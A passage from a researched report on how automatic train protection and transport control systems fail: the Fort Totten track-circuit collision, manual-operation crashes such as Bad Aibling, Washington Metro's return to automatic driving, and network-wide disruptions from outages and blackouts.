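Section B2-304 had failed to detect almost every train during the previous five days. Those trains had enough speed to coast into the next section, which detected them and restored their commands. Train 214 entered at about 25 mph, below its limit of 45 mph, because its operator was slowing for train 110. A train braking from 25 mph travels less than a third as far as one braking from 45 mph. The NTSB did not blame manual driving for the loss of detection and noted that congestion could have slowed an automatically driven train in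 the same way.

The protection system also kept no record of earlier train positions. It calculated each command from the sections that appeared occupied at that moment, so it could not detect that a train had entered B2-304 and never left. A backup like BART's, which keeps a section marked as occupied until the train is detected further on, would probably have held train 112 back.

### A false signal that passed for the real one

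In Washington's track circuits, a transmitter sent a coded audio signal through the rails to a receiver. The receiver kept a relay energized, which showed that section of track as vacant, until a train's wheels diverted the signal.

The electronics for the transmitter and the receiver sat on the same metal racks in a room at Fort Totten station. The fault began with parasitic oscillation, an unwanted signal that an amplifier produces by itself. It reached the receiver in four steps:

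1. The transmitter's output transistors produced short bursts of oscillation along with the intended signal.
2. The bursts spread through the metal parts that cooled the transistors and through the rack, without going near the rails.
3. An amplifier in a neighbouring module made the bursts stronger and passed them to the receiver.
4. The bursts occurred only while the transmitter was sending, so they had the same timing as the coded signal, and the receiver accepted them.

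Train 214's wheels diverted the real signal as they should have, but the false signal kept the relay energized. When investigators reached the equipment room, the relay still showed the section as vacant, even though both wrecked trains were in it.

The fault depended on a narrow range of settings. Five days before the accident, a crew had replaced one of the impedance bonds, which connect the circuit to the rails. They then had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the relay rise reliably. In later tests, the circuit failed to detect trains at 55 per cent but not at 30 or 60. Other modules began to oscillate after a reduction in power, so keeping the power low would not have reliably prevented the fault.

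Some technicians suspected another cause. The new bond came from a different manufacturer than the transmitter and receiver, and the technicians said mixing manufacturers often caused problems. Alstom, which had taken over the maker of the older equipment, had warned customers in 2004 against combining its parts with other companies' products.

The NTSB rejected this explanation. The modules oscillated with every make of bond investigators connected, and with a simulated load in place of the bonds. Another 26 circuits with mixed parts had no detection problems. The transit authority found the same kind of oscillation in 82 circuits made entirely from the older manufacturer's parts. The replacement work led to the failure because it prompted the crew to raise the power, but the defect was already in the older modules.

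A test of 1,482 circuits across the network in late 2009 found those 82. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the transit authority, only eight of them oscillated above the level at which the authority required a correction. The NTSB still called the rest an unacceptable risk and asked the authority to remove every module of that generation. The NTSB's position seems safer, because the strength of the oscillation changed with the power setting, and a circuit below the threshold could exceed it after the next adjustment.

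### Five days of warnings

The control centre's software raised an alarm each time section B2-304 appeared vacant while a train was on it. But across the network it raised about 3,000 such alarms a week, and another 5,000 for sections that appeared occupied when no train was there. That is an average of about one alarm every 76 seconds.

The transit authority had classified these alarms as minor. If a controller did not respond within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged the alarm and deleted it. Another rule removed a train from the display, without any alarm, if every sign of it disappeared for 30 seconds. Engineers had added this rule to clear the false trains that faulty circuits created, more than 1,000 a week. The rule could also have removed a real train that a circuit had stopped detecting.

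The NTSB concluded that the number of alarms had desensitised controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to notice the coming collision. Even an alert controller would have had less than a minute to work out what was wrong and radio an operator, and could not have changed the protection system's commands. The alarms would have been more useful to maintenance staff in the days before the collision.

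Maintenance staff had other evidence. B2-304 had been "bobbing", or flickering between vacant and occupied with no train nearby, since December 2007, when workers replaced its other bond during a power upgrade for longer trains. Staff opened a work order for this in February 2008 and closed it in September without recording what they had done, but the flickering continued.

The circuit was still flickering after the crew replaced the second bond on 17 June 2009. Their supervisor told them to watch two trains pass before they left. The crew leader believed the circuit had detected the first train properly, but the recorded data show that it had not. She reported the flickering, and the maintenance centre opened a work order at 6:50 a.m.

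Nobody acted on that order before the accident. It had no incident ticket, so it never appeared on the lists managers reviewed. Another crew tested the circuit soon afterwards without knowing about the order. They also saw the flickering, but did not report it because it stopped while they were looking for the cause.

Over the same five days, staff completed 48 other work orders, mostly for faults that prevented controllers from setting routes. These priorities are understandable on a busy railway, but they put repairing faults that delay trains ahead of repairing faults that remove protection. Trains were passing through B2-304 with hardly any delay. The installation crew's supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains", but that technicians should take a doubtful circuit out of service.

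A circuit on the other track near Fort Totten had this kind of fault for about 20 months. It began failing to detect trains in December 2007, also after workers replaced a bond, and a technician logged that it was not responding to a train. In January 2008, staff took it out of service, put back the original bond, adjusted the circuit, recorded it as working and returned it to use. It still failed intermittently to detect trains until August 2009, when workers replaced its transmitter and receiver.

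### The test that Rosslyn produced

The same kind of failure had nearly caused two collisions four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a controller sent a train the wrong way at Rosslyn station, and trains queued in the tunnel behind it. One stopped inside a 900-foot section whose circuit failed to detect it. The next train was running automatically and still had a speed command, but its operator saw the train ahead and stopped about 50 feet short of it. When the queue moved up, the circuit failed to detect this second train in the same section, and the operator of a third train stopped about 20 feet from it.

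An engineer learned of the problem about an hour and a half later, when he overheard a conversation while dealing with another fault. He and his colleagues examined the data, realised that the circuit had stopped detecting a train, and had staff keep other trains out of the section while a train was in it. They suspected a short circuit between two cables, but the fault disappeared when they cut the tie holding the cables together, so they could not prove it. They replaced every part of the circuit.

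One engineer kept the old modules in his office and examined them with an instrument that measured frequencies only up to 100 kilohertz, too low to show parasitic oscillation. In August 2009, investigators tested the same modules with suitable equipment and found oscillation like that at Fort Totten. Old records showed that the circuit had occasionally failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

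The engineers had not found the cause in 2005, but they had found a way to detect the fault. Technicians test a track circuit by placing a shunt across the rails to imitate a train's axle, which should make the relay drop. The standard procedure required this test at only one point, 10 feet inside the transmitter's end of the section. At Rosslyn, the engineers found that a circuit could pass at both ends and still fail to detect a train in the middle, so a bulletin on 19 June 2005 required a test in the middle as well.

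That test would have exposed the fault in B2-304. When investigators tried it, the circuit detected a shunt reliably at the transmitter's end, only intermittently at the receiver's end, and never in the middle. The maintenance crew who tested the circuit after the bond replacement had used a single shunt at the transmitter's end, so it passed. The installation crew's leader said she had used three shunts, but the NTSB doubted that any of them was in the middle.

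Investigators interviewed five technicians and one supervisor, all of whom had worked for the Metro at the time of the Rosslyn incident. None of them knew of the 2005 bulletin. The form for recording tests had boxes for the two ends of a section but none for the middle. A second bulletin, in 2006, required three shunts after the kind of work done at Fort Totten, but the supervisor thought it applied only to a different type of bond.

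The NTSB had raised this communication problem after a fatal collision on the same network in 1996, when it asked the transit authority to make sure that staff signed for new instructions and understood them. The authority adopted a rule requiring signatures, and the NTSB closed the recommendation in 1997. The authority kept signature sheets for only two years, so those for the two bulletins were gone by 2009. Signatures would have shown only that technicians had received the bulletins, not that they had changed how they tested circuits.

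Engineers had also written software after Rosslyn to search the recorded data for lost trains. A four-car train cannot completely leave a section less than three seconds after entering the next one, so if the section behind clears sooner, its circuit has probably lost the train. The engineers ran this check weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and recommended running it monthly on data from three hours of busy service. Managers said staff were doing so, but nobody could produce records of the checks.

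Even if staff had followed that advice, they might well have missed the fault in B2-304. The circuit had been failing to detect nearly every train for only five days, so a check on one random day a month would have had about a one-in-six chance of catching it. But monthly checks would have had many chances to catch the circuit on the other track, which had failed repeatedly over 20 months, and finding it might have led engineers to the cause. After the accident, the authority began running the check twice a day.

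In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB gave the failure to adopt the Rosslyn test the same standing as the faulty modules. It also criticised weak oversight. In February 2010, 48 corrective plans from earlier audits were still open, two of them related to Rosslyn. The regional committee that oversaw the Metro had no power to make the authority complete them.

### What fail-safe design missed

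The NTSB had argued against relying on fail-safe design long before Fort Totten. On 2 October 1972, a BART train ran past Fremont station in California and into a sandpile meant to stop overrunning trains. *Fixing BART* (Friedlander, 1975) traces the overrun to a crystal oscillator in the automatic driving equipment, which led to a wrong speed command.

A crystal oscillator provides a steady reference frequency for electronic equipment. If the frequency shifts, the equipment may still produce a command, but the wrong one. Designing a train to stop when it receives no command does not guard against a wrong command that looks valid. Protection was supposed to catch such driving errors, but at Fremont it evidently did not.

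The investigations that followed found problems elsewhere in the system. Friedlander reports in *Bigger bugs in Bart?* that Battelle, a research organisation, found that train detection could become unsafe if several circuits failed at once. A later panel's report led to a backup for the protection system, at a cost of about a million dollars.

The NTSB's *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973) recommended that railways abandon the fail-safe concept and adopt organised safety management and engineering instead. Equipment that fails safely is still better than equipment that does not, so the recommendation makes more sense as a warning against treating fail-safe parts as proof that a whole system is safe. The NTSB (1973) also wanted any state agency that authorised a rapid transit system to be able to define the system's safety criteria and decide what evidence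 the operator must provide. The committee overseeing Washington's Metro in 2009 could not set or enforce safety standards.

The NTSB had already similarly advised Washington's transit authority in 1970, while the Metro was under construction, to develop the ability to analyse the safety of the whole system. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 1975 as acceptably met.

The authority's 1980 study was a fault tree analysis, which begins with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. The study missed failures inside the track circuits and assigned no probabilities to the failures it did include.

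It is unclear whether a fuller analysis would have predicted the oscillation. Engineers knew that this type of amplifier was prone to it, and the manufacturer had seen continuous oscillation before but considered that form harmless. But the analysts would not have needed to identify the exact cause of a false signal. Including a branch for "the receiver accepts a false signal" would have been enough to make them ask whether the system needed a backup.

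The 1996 collision in Washington involved a different weakness. On 6 January, a four-car train ran past the platform at Shady Grove and continued about 470 feet into a yard, where it hit an empty standing train. The operator died, and the two passengers were unhurt. The NTSB examined whether the cars' braking was compatible with the automatic control system's design. A system that calculates when to brake can work as designed and still run a train too far if the brakes are weaker than its designers assumed.

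### Missing restrictions on the Cambrian Line

The Cambrian Line had used a pilot installation of ETCS since 2011, with speed limits shown in the cab instead of on lineside signals. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran without receiving data on temporary speed restrictions, according to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the restriction was 30 km/h, but nobody was hurt.

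The restriction was there to give people on the crossing enough warning. A train 200 metres from the crossing reaches it in 24 seconds at 30 km/h, but in only 9 seconds at 80 km/h. No one on board would have been in unusual danger, and the train was not close to another one, so neither the interlocking nor train detection could have detected this loss of protection.

The signalling computer had restarted automatically the evening before and had not loaded the speed restrictions, according to Network Rail's summary of the investigation. A display nevertheless showed them as ready to send to trains. The restart was routine, according to Modern Railways, and the signallers had no indication that anything was wrong. They found out because a driver noticed that the long-standing restrictions were missing from his display. RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) records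 that he mentioned this while talking to the signaller.

When the restriction data was missing, trains received the normal higher limit instead of being stopped, as they would be if a track circuit lost its signal. This happened because an empty list of restrictions looked the same whether the data had been lost or the line had no restrictions. A system could avoid this by keeping trains stopped after a restart until it had confirmed that the list was complete, but a minor data fault would then stop the whole line.

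The display made the failure harder to find because it took its information from elsewhere in the system rather than from what the trains were actually receiving. A signaller checking it could confirm only the restrictions the railway intended to send.

Simon French, then RAIB's Chief Inspector, said that much of the experience with the pilot installation had been positive, although some incidents had been potentially dangerous.

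### Comparing the causes

The table also includes the 2022 wiring fault at South Wingfield, described earlier. These six cases were chosen because something went wrong and official investigators examined it, and three come from one network. They can show how protection fails but not how often, and the proportions in the table don't apply beyond these cases.

| Date and place | Outcome | What failed | Kind of fault | Did the system detect its own failure? |
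|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 1972, Fremont | Train overran into a sandpile | Crystal oscillator | Hardware | Apparently not |
| 6 January 1996, Shady Grove | 1 killed | Train did not stop at the platform | Possibly a mismatch between brakes and control design | Unclear |
| 7 June 2005, Rosslyn | Two near-collisions | Track circuit | Hardware | Not in time, as two operators had to brake |
| 22 June 2009, Fort Totten | 9 killed, 52 taken to hospital | Track circuit | Hardware and maintenance | It raised alarms but did not stop trains |
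| 20 October 2017, Cambrian Line | Four trains without restrictions, no accident | Loading of data after a restart | Software and data | No, a screen showed the data as loaded |
| 26 October 2022, South Wingfield | Train could not stop at a red signal, no collision | Signal wiring | Wiring and testing | Apparently not |

The faults differed, but in at least five of the six cases the equipment kept producing output that looked normal. It sent a speed command at Fremont, showed an empty track at Rosslyn and Fort Totten, displayed green signals at South Wingfield, and gave trains on the Cambrian Line a speed limit that was too high. Designers can fairly easily make equipment stop trains when information is missing, but to catch wrong information they need a second source to compare it with, such as the train's previous position or the data the train actually received.

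Several failures followed a change to the system. Fort Totten had a replacement bond and a higher power setting, South Wingfield had new wiring, and the Cambrian Line had a restart. At Cayce in 2018, a passenger train hit a freight train while workers had the signals switched off to install PTC. But railways replace parts and restart computers all the time, almost always without an accident, so we can't tell from these cases how often such work leads to a failure. The Rosslyn circuit is an exception, since it had been failing to detect trains for more than 16 years before the near-collisions, and no known change had set off the fault.

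A more useful similarity is that the checks after the work did not reveal the danger. Technicians at Fort Totten tested the circuit where it still worked, and testing at South Wingfield missed the wiring fault. In both cases, staff had reason to trust unsafe equipment because a test had been completed. A test after maintenance therefore needs to cover the dangerous ways the equipment could fail, including those revealed by earlier incidents, and someone needs to check that technicians are carrying it out.

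## What happens when people take over from failed automation?

After a fault stops the trains, staff often have to move them before the equipment is repaired. They do this in degraded mode, with manual procedures replacing the part of the automatic protection that is unavailable. In Shanghai in 2011, Bad Aibling in Germany in 2016 and Kuala Lumpur in 2021, staff working manually let two trains onto the same stretch of track. Automatic control had failed along the line in Shanghai and on one train in Kuala Lumpur. At Bad Aibling, it was working correctly when a dispatcher overrode it.

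### What each procedure removes

| Procedure | Automatic check removed | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on sight | Proof that the track ahead is clear | The driver goes slowly enough to stop within the distance he or she can see |
| Telephone block working | Train detection and signals between stations | Staff at one station hold the next train until the station ahead reports that the last one has arrived |
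| Overriding a signal | The interlocking's check for conflicting trains | The dispatcher confirms that the section is clear and that no other train has permission to enter it |
| Cutting out protection | Automatic braking at speed limits and red signals | The driver obeys signals and speed limits, under instructions from the control centre |

A track circuit checks for a train continuously, while manual procedures depend on someone checking correctly at the right moment. Under telephone block working, one wrong report can send a train into an occupied section.

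Driving on sight mainly protects against stationary obstacles on the track. A driver who can stop within the visible distance may still hit an oncoming train, because that train also travels part of the distance. The American rule of stopping within half the visible distance allows for this, but only if both drivers follow it.

### Shanghai: the signalling had failed

According to official findings reported in Shine's *12 Metro officials sanctioned in big crash*, the Shanghai metro collision of 27 September 2011 followed electrical work that the operator had authorised at Xintiandi station without turning off the power. An electrician damaged the supply, and the station lost power at 1:58 p.m. This blacked out the signalling on Line 10, so staff began directing trains by telephone, at reduced speed.

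ABC News' *Shanghai Subway Crash Enrages Chinese 'Netizens'* (2011) puts the collision at 2:51 p.m., 53 minutes after the power loss. The city's work safety authority found that dispatchers had issued several wrong orders in that time, according to *China says negligence caused Shanghai subway crash*. One train hit another that had stopped between two stations, the kind of collision telephone block working is meant to prevent. Wu (2011), in *Negligence cited in subway accident*, reports 295 injuries and no deaths.

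The investigators blamed human error and had 12 people punished. But Wu also lists faulty installation of backup power as a cause. Working backup power might have kept the signalling on, so that the dispatchers didn't have to track the trains themselves.

### Kuala Lumpur: one train had failed

On the evening of 24 May 2021, an empty train on the automatic Kelana Jaya line broke down in a tunnel between Kampung Baru and KLCC stations. A driver went to drive it manually to a point where it could rejoin automatic operation. Meanwhile, the control centre held a passenger train at KLCC by reserving the route manually, according to the car-news site WapCar.

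The Malaysian transport minister presented the investigation committee's findings in June. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) quotes him as saying that the driver did not periodically report the numbers of the track sections he passed, as he should have. The driver also went in the wrong direction. WapCar reports that the control centre lifted the reservation before the empty train was safely back in automatic mode. The passenger train left KLCC and collided head-on with the empty train. The Rakyat Post (2021) gives an early count of 213 injured, 47 of them seriously.

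The section numbers mattered because the control centre would have known from them where the train was and which way it was moving. The collision took two mistakes together, because the passenger train would have stayed in the station if the reservation had remained in place. The committee found no problem with the trains' maintenance, according to The Vibes (2021), but The Weekend Leader's *KL metro collision due to non-compliance with operating procedures* lists weaknesses in the drivers' written procedures among the causes. Following those procedures more strictly would therefore not have fully solved the problem.

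### Bad Aibling: nothing had failed

The line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor in Bavaria has a single track. On 9 February 2016, a westbound train was due to wait at Kolbermoor for an eastbound one to arrive. One dispatcher in Bad Aibling controlled the signals at both stations. *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), by the federal rail accident investigators (Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung), reconstructs the events, with the times of the two overrides taken from the dispatcher's memory.

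| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 06:38:35 | The dispatcher clears the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor, which he should not have done until the eastbound train had arrived |
| From 06:39 | He tries to clear the eastbound train out of Bad Aibling, but the interlocking keeps its signal red |
| 06:43 | He overrides that signal |
| 06:45 | He overrides a second signal further along, and the westbound train leaves Kolbermoor on green |
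| 06:46:20 | He makes an emergency call, but selects a group that does not include the drivers |
| 06:47:02 | Damage to the overhead line causes a short circuit as the trains collide |

The collision killed 11 people, and one of the seriously injured died two months later.

The interlocking had kept the eastbound signal red because the westbound train already had permission to use the track. The dispatcher took this for a fault. He first tried to release the lock by pressing an auxiliary button together with a signal button, but that combination had no effect. If he had used the signal button for the opposite direction, the lock would have released and the westbound train's signal would have turned red.

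He then used a substitute signal called Zs 1, which authorises a driver to pass a red signal. The rules required him first to confirm that the previous train had cleared the section, or else to order the eastbound driver to proceed on sight. He did neither, and relied on the lights on his control panel, which the rules did not allow in this situation. The track was empty when he gave the first override, but the override was dangerous because the westbound train, which had not yet left, had permission to do so.

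The panel made this hard to see. When the dispatcher set a route on the neighbouring stretch of line, the track lit up yellow on the panel, but the stretch to Kolbermoor stayed dark. The panel also lacked arrows showing which direction had permission. A 1984 instruction had called for the railway to add direction controls to installations like this one, but only as funds allowed.

The dispatcher had also been playing a game on his phone for about 22 of the 31 minutes up to 06:40:47. The investigators concluded from their human-factors analysis that this contributed to his confusion about where the trains would pass. They could not establish whether he would have made the first mistake without the phone. He was not playing when he gave the overrides.

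According to the investigators, the right emergency call could still have prevented the collision. They recommended combining the two kinds of call under one button. They also questioned the override signal, noting that only Germany and Austria let dispatchers use one freely without requiring the train to run on sight or much more slowly.

The equipment could, for example, block the override when a train has permission to come the other way, which would have prevented the Bad Aibling collision. But if the direction lock stuck, the equipment would also block the override when staff needed it, so they would need another, slower way to move the train.

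Mistakes of this kind can also happen without a phone or an unusual panel. ATSB's *Safeworking incident involving MTM trains 3148 and 7255, Ferntree Gully, Victoria* (2025), an official Australian report, describes a passenger train that entered a single-track section in Melbourne in February 2024 with a station officer's permission. An empty train had already entered from the other end and stopped at a red signal about halfway along.

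### Washington's return to automatic driving

Washington's Metro allows a comparison of manual and automatic driving in normal service. After the Fort Totten collision in 2009, operators drove trains manually for 15 years. The transit authority, WMATA, restored automatic driving on the Red Line on 15 December 2024, on the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025, and on the other three lines after that.

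At first, Red Line trains ran past their stopping points much more often than trains elsewhere. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) gives the number of station overruns. The last column assumes the Red Line makes up a quarter of the system, roughly the share a safety engineer gave in Fox 5 DC's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns*.

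| Period | Manual driving, system-wide | Red Line, automatic | Red Line rate compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 24 | 84 | 10.5 times |
| 16 January to 15 February | 24 | 69 | 8.6 times |
| 16 February to 15 March | 25 | 46 | 5.5 times |
| 16 March to 5 April | 17 | 13 | 2.3 times |

Overruns were still rare, at about one in every 3,200 automatic stops. More than a fifth happened at one station, Judiciary Square. WMATA found that one series of cars was falsely detecting the coils there that guide a train to its stopping point, which was a fault in the driving function, not in the protection function.

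People caused some of the overruns too. WMATA issued new instructions to operators and began disabling a button that cancelled station stops. The Green and Yellow lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days, compared with 40 on the Red Line. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025) quotes a regulator's engineer who credited the improvement to lessons from the Red Line. Operators with years of practice at driving by hand had needed to learn to work with the automatic system.

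Because of the overruns, the independent regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, refused in April 2025 to let WMATA extend automatic driving. It allowed the extension on the Green and Yellow lines in May and on the remaining lines in June. The Commission's *Red Signal Overrun Events* (2025) lists its conditions, which included monthly reports on whether staff were following the rules and a schedule for disabling the cancel button. WMATA also had to restore a rule requiring operators to contact controllers, or find another way to protect track workers from automatic trains.

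The end-to-end journey time on the Red Line fell from 70 to 66 minutes. But WMATA raised train speeds when it restored automatic driving, so automation may not account for all of the reduction. WMATA's update gives no figures for speeding. Automatic driving had limited scope to reduce speeding, because protection enforced the maximum speed in both periods.

WMATA also reported no red signal overruns on the Red Line from December to April, compared with three on the lines still under manual control. This is very weak evidence, because if driving mode made no difference and the Red Line accounted for a quarter of the risk, there would still be a 42 per cent chance that all three happened on other lines.

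The later totals are less encouraging. The Commission's *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Yard* (2026) counts 14 red signal overruns in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Its *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counts another 11 in the first half of 2026. That is twice the 2025 rate, but the Commission gives the increase as 83 per cent because it rounds the 2025 average up to one a month.

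These totals are weak evidence about automatic driving because they include vehicles that people still drive by hand. Seven of the 11 overruns in 2025 happened in rail yards, according to the Commission's *Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard* (2026), and automatic driving is not used there or on maintenance vehicles. If the true rate had not changed since 2025, chance alone would produce a half-year at least this bad about 8 per cent of the time.

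### Does automation remove the practice people need?

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this problem and draws mainly on industrial process control. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to do the parts they could not automate, including dealing with failures. People lose skills they do not use. They also learn how a system behaves mostly by controlling it, so someone who has only watched it may not understand it well enough to diagnose a fault. Operators get less practice when the automation is more reliable, so they need more training.

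Washington's plans fit the first part of her argument. The Commission's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) lists situations where WMATA expected operators would still need to drive manually, including slippery rails, work crews on the track, and trains in both directions sharing one track. Operators therefore practice less in ordinary conditions but still have to drive in some of the hardest ones.

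The rise in red signal overruns in 2026 fits a loss of operator skill but does not establish it. Drivers of maintenance vehicles never had automatic driving, so it cannot have reduced their practice, and a year is a short time for skills built up over many years to fade. There were also 14 overruns in 2024, when operators drove by hand for almost the whole year, so daily practice does not prevent these mistakes. A proper test would compare overruns per hour of manual driving among operators with different amounts of recent practice.

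Bad Aibling gives more specific support. The dispatcher had never had to make a real emergency call before he chose the wrong one, and the human-factors analysis found the existing practice inadequate. Signal overrides were more common. Apart from the two on the day of the accident, the signal box recorded ten in about three months, or one every nine days. If five dispatchers had shared the work equally, each would have given one about every six weeks. The dispatcher knew how to give an override, but he did not first work out why the signal had stayed red, and the rulebook contained no instruction to do so.

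One countermeasure is to schedule regular manual driving, which keeps up drivers' feel for braking and knowledge of the line but probably makes journeys slower. Such practice might have helped the driver in Kuala Lumpur who set off in the wrong direction, but it would have done little for the dispatchers in Shanghai and Bad Aibling, whose task was to know which trains had permission to move.

Dispatchers cannot safely practise overriding a working interlocking with real trains, so they need simulators. The German investigators recommended using simulators more and covering boredom and distraction in training. They based this on their analysis of the accident, not on a measured reduction in errors among dispatchers trained that way.

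Some simulator exercises should also include a signal that stays red because another train is coming. If every signal that stays red in the simulator does so because of a fault, dispatchers will learn to assume a fault, as the dispatcher at Bad Aibling did.

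## How far do transport control failures spread, and what does stopping safely cost?

Leaving stopped trains where they are avoids the risks of moving them manually, but each stopped train holds up the trains behind it. On 9 August 2019, the frequency of Britain's electricity supply dipped for about half a minute. Protective software shut down dozens of trains in south-east England, and rail services took up to a day to recover.

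### Why a stopped train is safer than a stopped power grid

A train stopped with its brakes on cannot run into anything, and it stays stopped without power or a working computer. As long as train detection works, the protection system keeps the next train from hitting it. One fault can therefore stop a long line of trains without each stop making a collision more likely. A red light limits harm in a similar way, but only if drivers obey it.

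An aircraft in flight must keep moving to stay in the air, has limited fuel, and needs a free runway to land. If an air traffic control centre fails, controllers can quickly halt departures, but they still have to guide the aircraft already flying to a landing. Aviation therefore depends on backup systems that keep working when the main ones fail.

A power grid has no simple safe state either, because generators must match demand from one second to the next. A generator can disconnect to avoid damage, but the others then have to make up the loss, which can push them past their own limits. Generator disconnections and gaps in voltage control were among the many interacting causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, according to the final report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

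The closest a power grid can come to stopping safely is to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. In Britain in 2019, this left 1.1 million customers without power for 15 to 45 minutes, according to The Sunday Post. In Spain and Portugal, the grid collapsed and some areas had no power for up to 16 hours, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

Air travel was nevertheless less disrupted than rail that day. The Spanish prime minister's office, La Moncloa (2025), said that airlines had cancelled only 344 of the country's 6,000 scheduled flights, although some control towers had stopped working. Aircraft carry their own fuel, while most trains drew power from the failed grid. Being able to stop safely made the trains less dangerous but did not help them restart.

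### How one queue becomes many

In the 1981 SCOOT report, Hunt and colleagues describe how a queue that starts at a single bottleneck on the road grows back into the junction upstream. That junction can then pass less traffic, so queues form on its other approaches, and the congestion can spread across a large part of a town in what they call a "domino" effect.

Suppose an empty street has room for 25 queuing cars, 12 cars enter it each minute, and only 7 can leave. It will be full in five minutes. If the next car then has to wait at the upstream junction, it may block cars behind it that want to turn into streets with room. Drivers who enter the junction anyway may block the crossing traffic too.

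SCOOT's upstream detectors let the optimiser change the timings before this happens. But once stationary cars cover a detector, the pattern it records depends partly on the queue, so the system has less of the information it needs to coordinate the signals and clear the congestion.

Trains can pass one another only where there is a second track and points to reach it. If trains run every three minutes and one stops for half an hour, staff have to hold or divert about ten trains behind it. Those trains then arrive too late for their return trips, and their drivers may be in the wrong city for their next shift.

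These knock-on effects can reach places where all the equipment works. When the train radio failed in northern Germany in 2022, trains between Berlin and Cologne were also disrupted, although the failure had not directly affected either city, according to MooseJawToday's *Sabotage hits trains in north Germany, forcing 3-hour halt*.

### When one cause hits everything at once

Queues spread from one place to the next, while a shared cause can stop many places at once. If a railway had 33 control centres and each failed independently on one day in 1,000, two or more would fail on the same day about once every 2,000 days, and 19 would practically never fail on the same day.

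On 17 March 2022, 19 of Poland's 33 local rail traffic control centres failed. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, an article by Zubrzycka-Wasil from the state audit office, puts the affected lines at 1,123 km. The railway withdrew 457 trains and ran another 1,328 late, often by more than two hours. Dawn's *Computer glitch disrupts rail services in Europe, Asia* (2022) reports that the failure began at 3 a.m. GMT and cites the railway's lower figure from that day, 820 km.

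The Oman Observer reports that the manufacturer, Alstom, blamed a "time formatting error" in a signalling system that originally came from Bombardier, a company it had bought the year before. Alstom ruled out a cyberattack. The same fault disrupted trains in Italy and affected India and Thailand, according to *Railway traffic in Italy and Poland disturbed by signalling system crash* (2022). Alstom's description does not explain how a wrongly formatted time disabled the control centres. But a fault in handling time can easily affect every location at once, because correctly set clocks all reach the same moment together.

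TVN24's *Major traffic control outage halts trains across Poland* (2022) quotes the infrastructure minister as saying that the failure affected about 80 per cent of rail traffic. The railway delayed nearly three trains for each one it cancelled.

On 8 October 2022, saboteurs in Germany cut cables carrying GSM-R, the digital radio that connects train drivers with control centres. Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, had to stop trains in the north, according to DW's *Deutsche Bahn says sabotage behind massive train disruption* (2022). The Wikipedia article *October 2022 German railway attack* adds that the saboteurs cut two cables, one near Herne and one in Berlin, that were meant to back each other up. If so, the backup protected the radio against an accidental break but not against someone who knew where both cables ran.

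A larger failure followed on 23 June 2026, without sabotage. Rhein-Zeitung's *Ausfall des Funksystems* traces it to a software error caused by the planned replacement of a network switch. The error should have produced a fault message that moved the radio to a twin system, but it did not. The twin was working, so staff could have switched to it by hand, but they first had to rule out a cyberattack.

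When the radio failed, staff followed a mandatory procedure to hold passenger trains at stations and park freight trains. *German rail service resumes after nationwide breakdown* (Rahn, Majumdar and Dockery, 2026) reports that this stopped nearly the entire network. Holding trains at stations, where passengers could get off, was much less dangerous than halting every train where it was.

### Thirty-three seconds in Britain

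Britain's 2019 power cut shows how a precaution that is sensible for one train can cause trouble when it triggers across a whole fleet at once. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), several generators disconnected at about 4:52 p.m., probably after a lightning strike. The supply frequency fell from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz and stayed below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds. Most trains kept running, but two related types built by Siemens shut down within a fifth of a second.

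The shutdown was justified because a train's power converter can create electrical interference that affects signalling circuits when the supply frequency is out of range. Stopping the converter removes the danger, but the danger also ends when the frequency returns to normal, so the trains could have restarted automatically.

Siemens had recently changed how drivers could restart the trains. Under the older software, version 3.25, a driver could clear a shutdown by resetting the battery. A driver anxious to get moving might restore power to equipment with a dangerous fault and perhaps start a fire. Version 3.27 prevented this by requiring a technician with a laptop after certain faults, including low supply frequency.

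Most of the other triggers involve a fault on one train, which one technician can deal with. But a low frequency affects every train on the supply, and those with the same software react in the same way. The railway initially sent out 18 technicians, too few for the number of stopped trains, some of which were hard to reach.

The Office of Rail and Road counts 29 shutdowns, 22 of which needed a technician, but in its conclusion it reports that 30 trains did. According to an interim government report quoted by Resilience First (2019), there were 60 shutdowns, and drivers restarted about half of the trains. The railway cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part.

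Even so, the Office of Rail and Road thought the railway had coped well in many ways, given how widespread the power disturbance was. Most trains kept running, and the signalling had few problems.

### The Iberian blackout

During the blackout in Spain, the control centres kept running on batteries and generators, but the trains had no power to move. *Impact of the blackout on the Spanish railway system*, a presentation by Adif, which runs the tracks, counts 1,879 affected trains and 10,474 km of electrified line. About 13 hours after the blackout began, 135 trains were still standing in unusual places.

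Adif sent out 13 hybrid locomotives, which completed 20 rescues, the last on the following afternoon. More than 12,000 passengers spent the night in stations. When power returned, Adif still had to reorganise the whole service because trains and drivers were out of place. Staff also had to run some trains by telephone block working, the manual method in use before the 2011 Shanghai collision.

### Robotaxis at dark signals

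On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage shut off many traffic signals and left driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stationary in traffic lanes and junctions.

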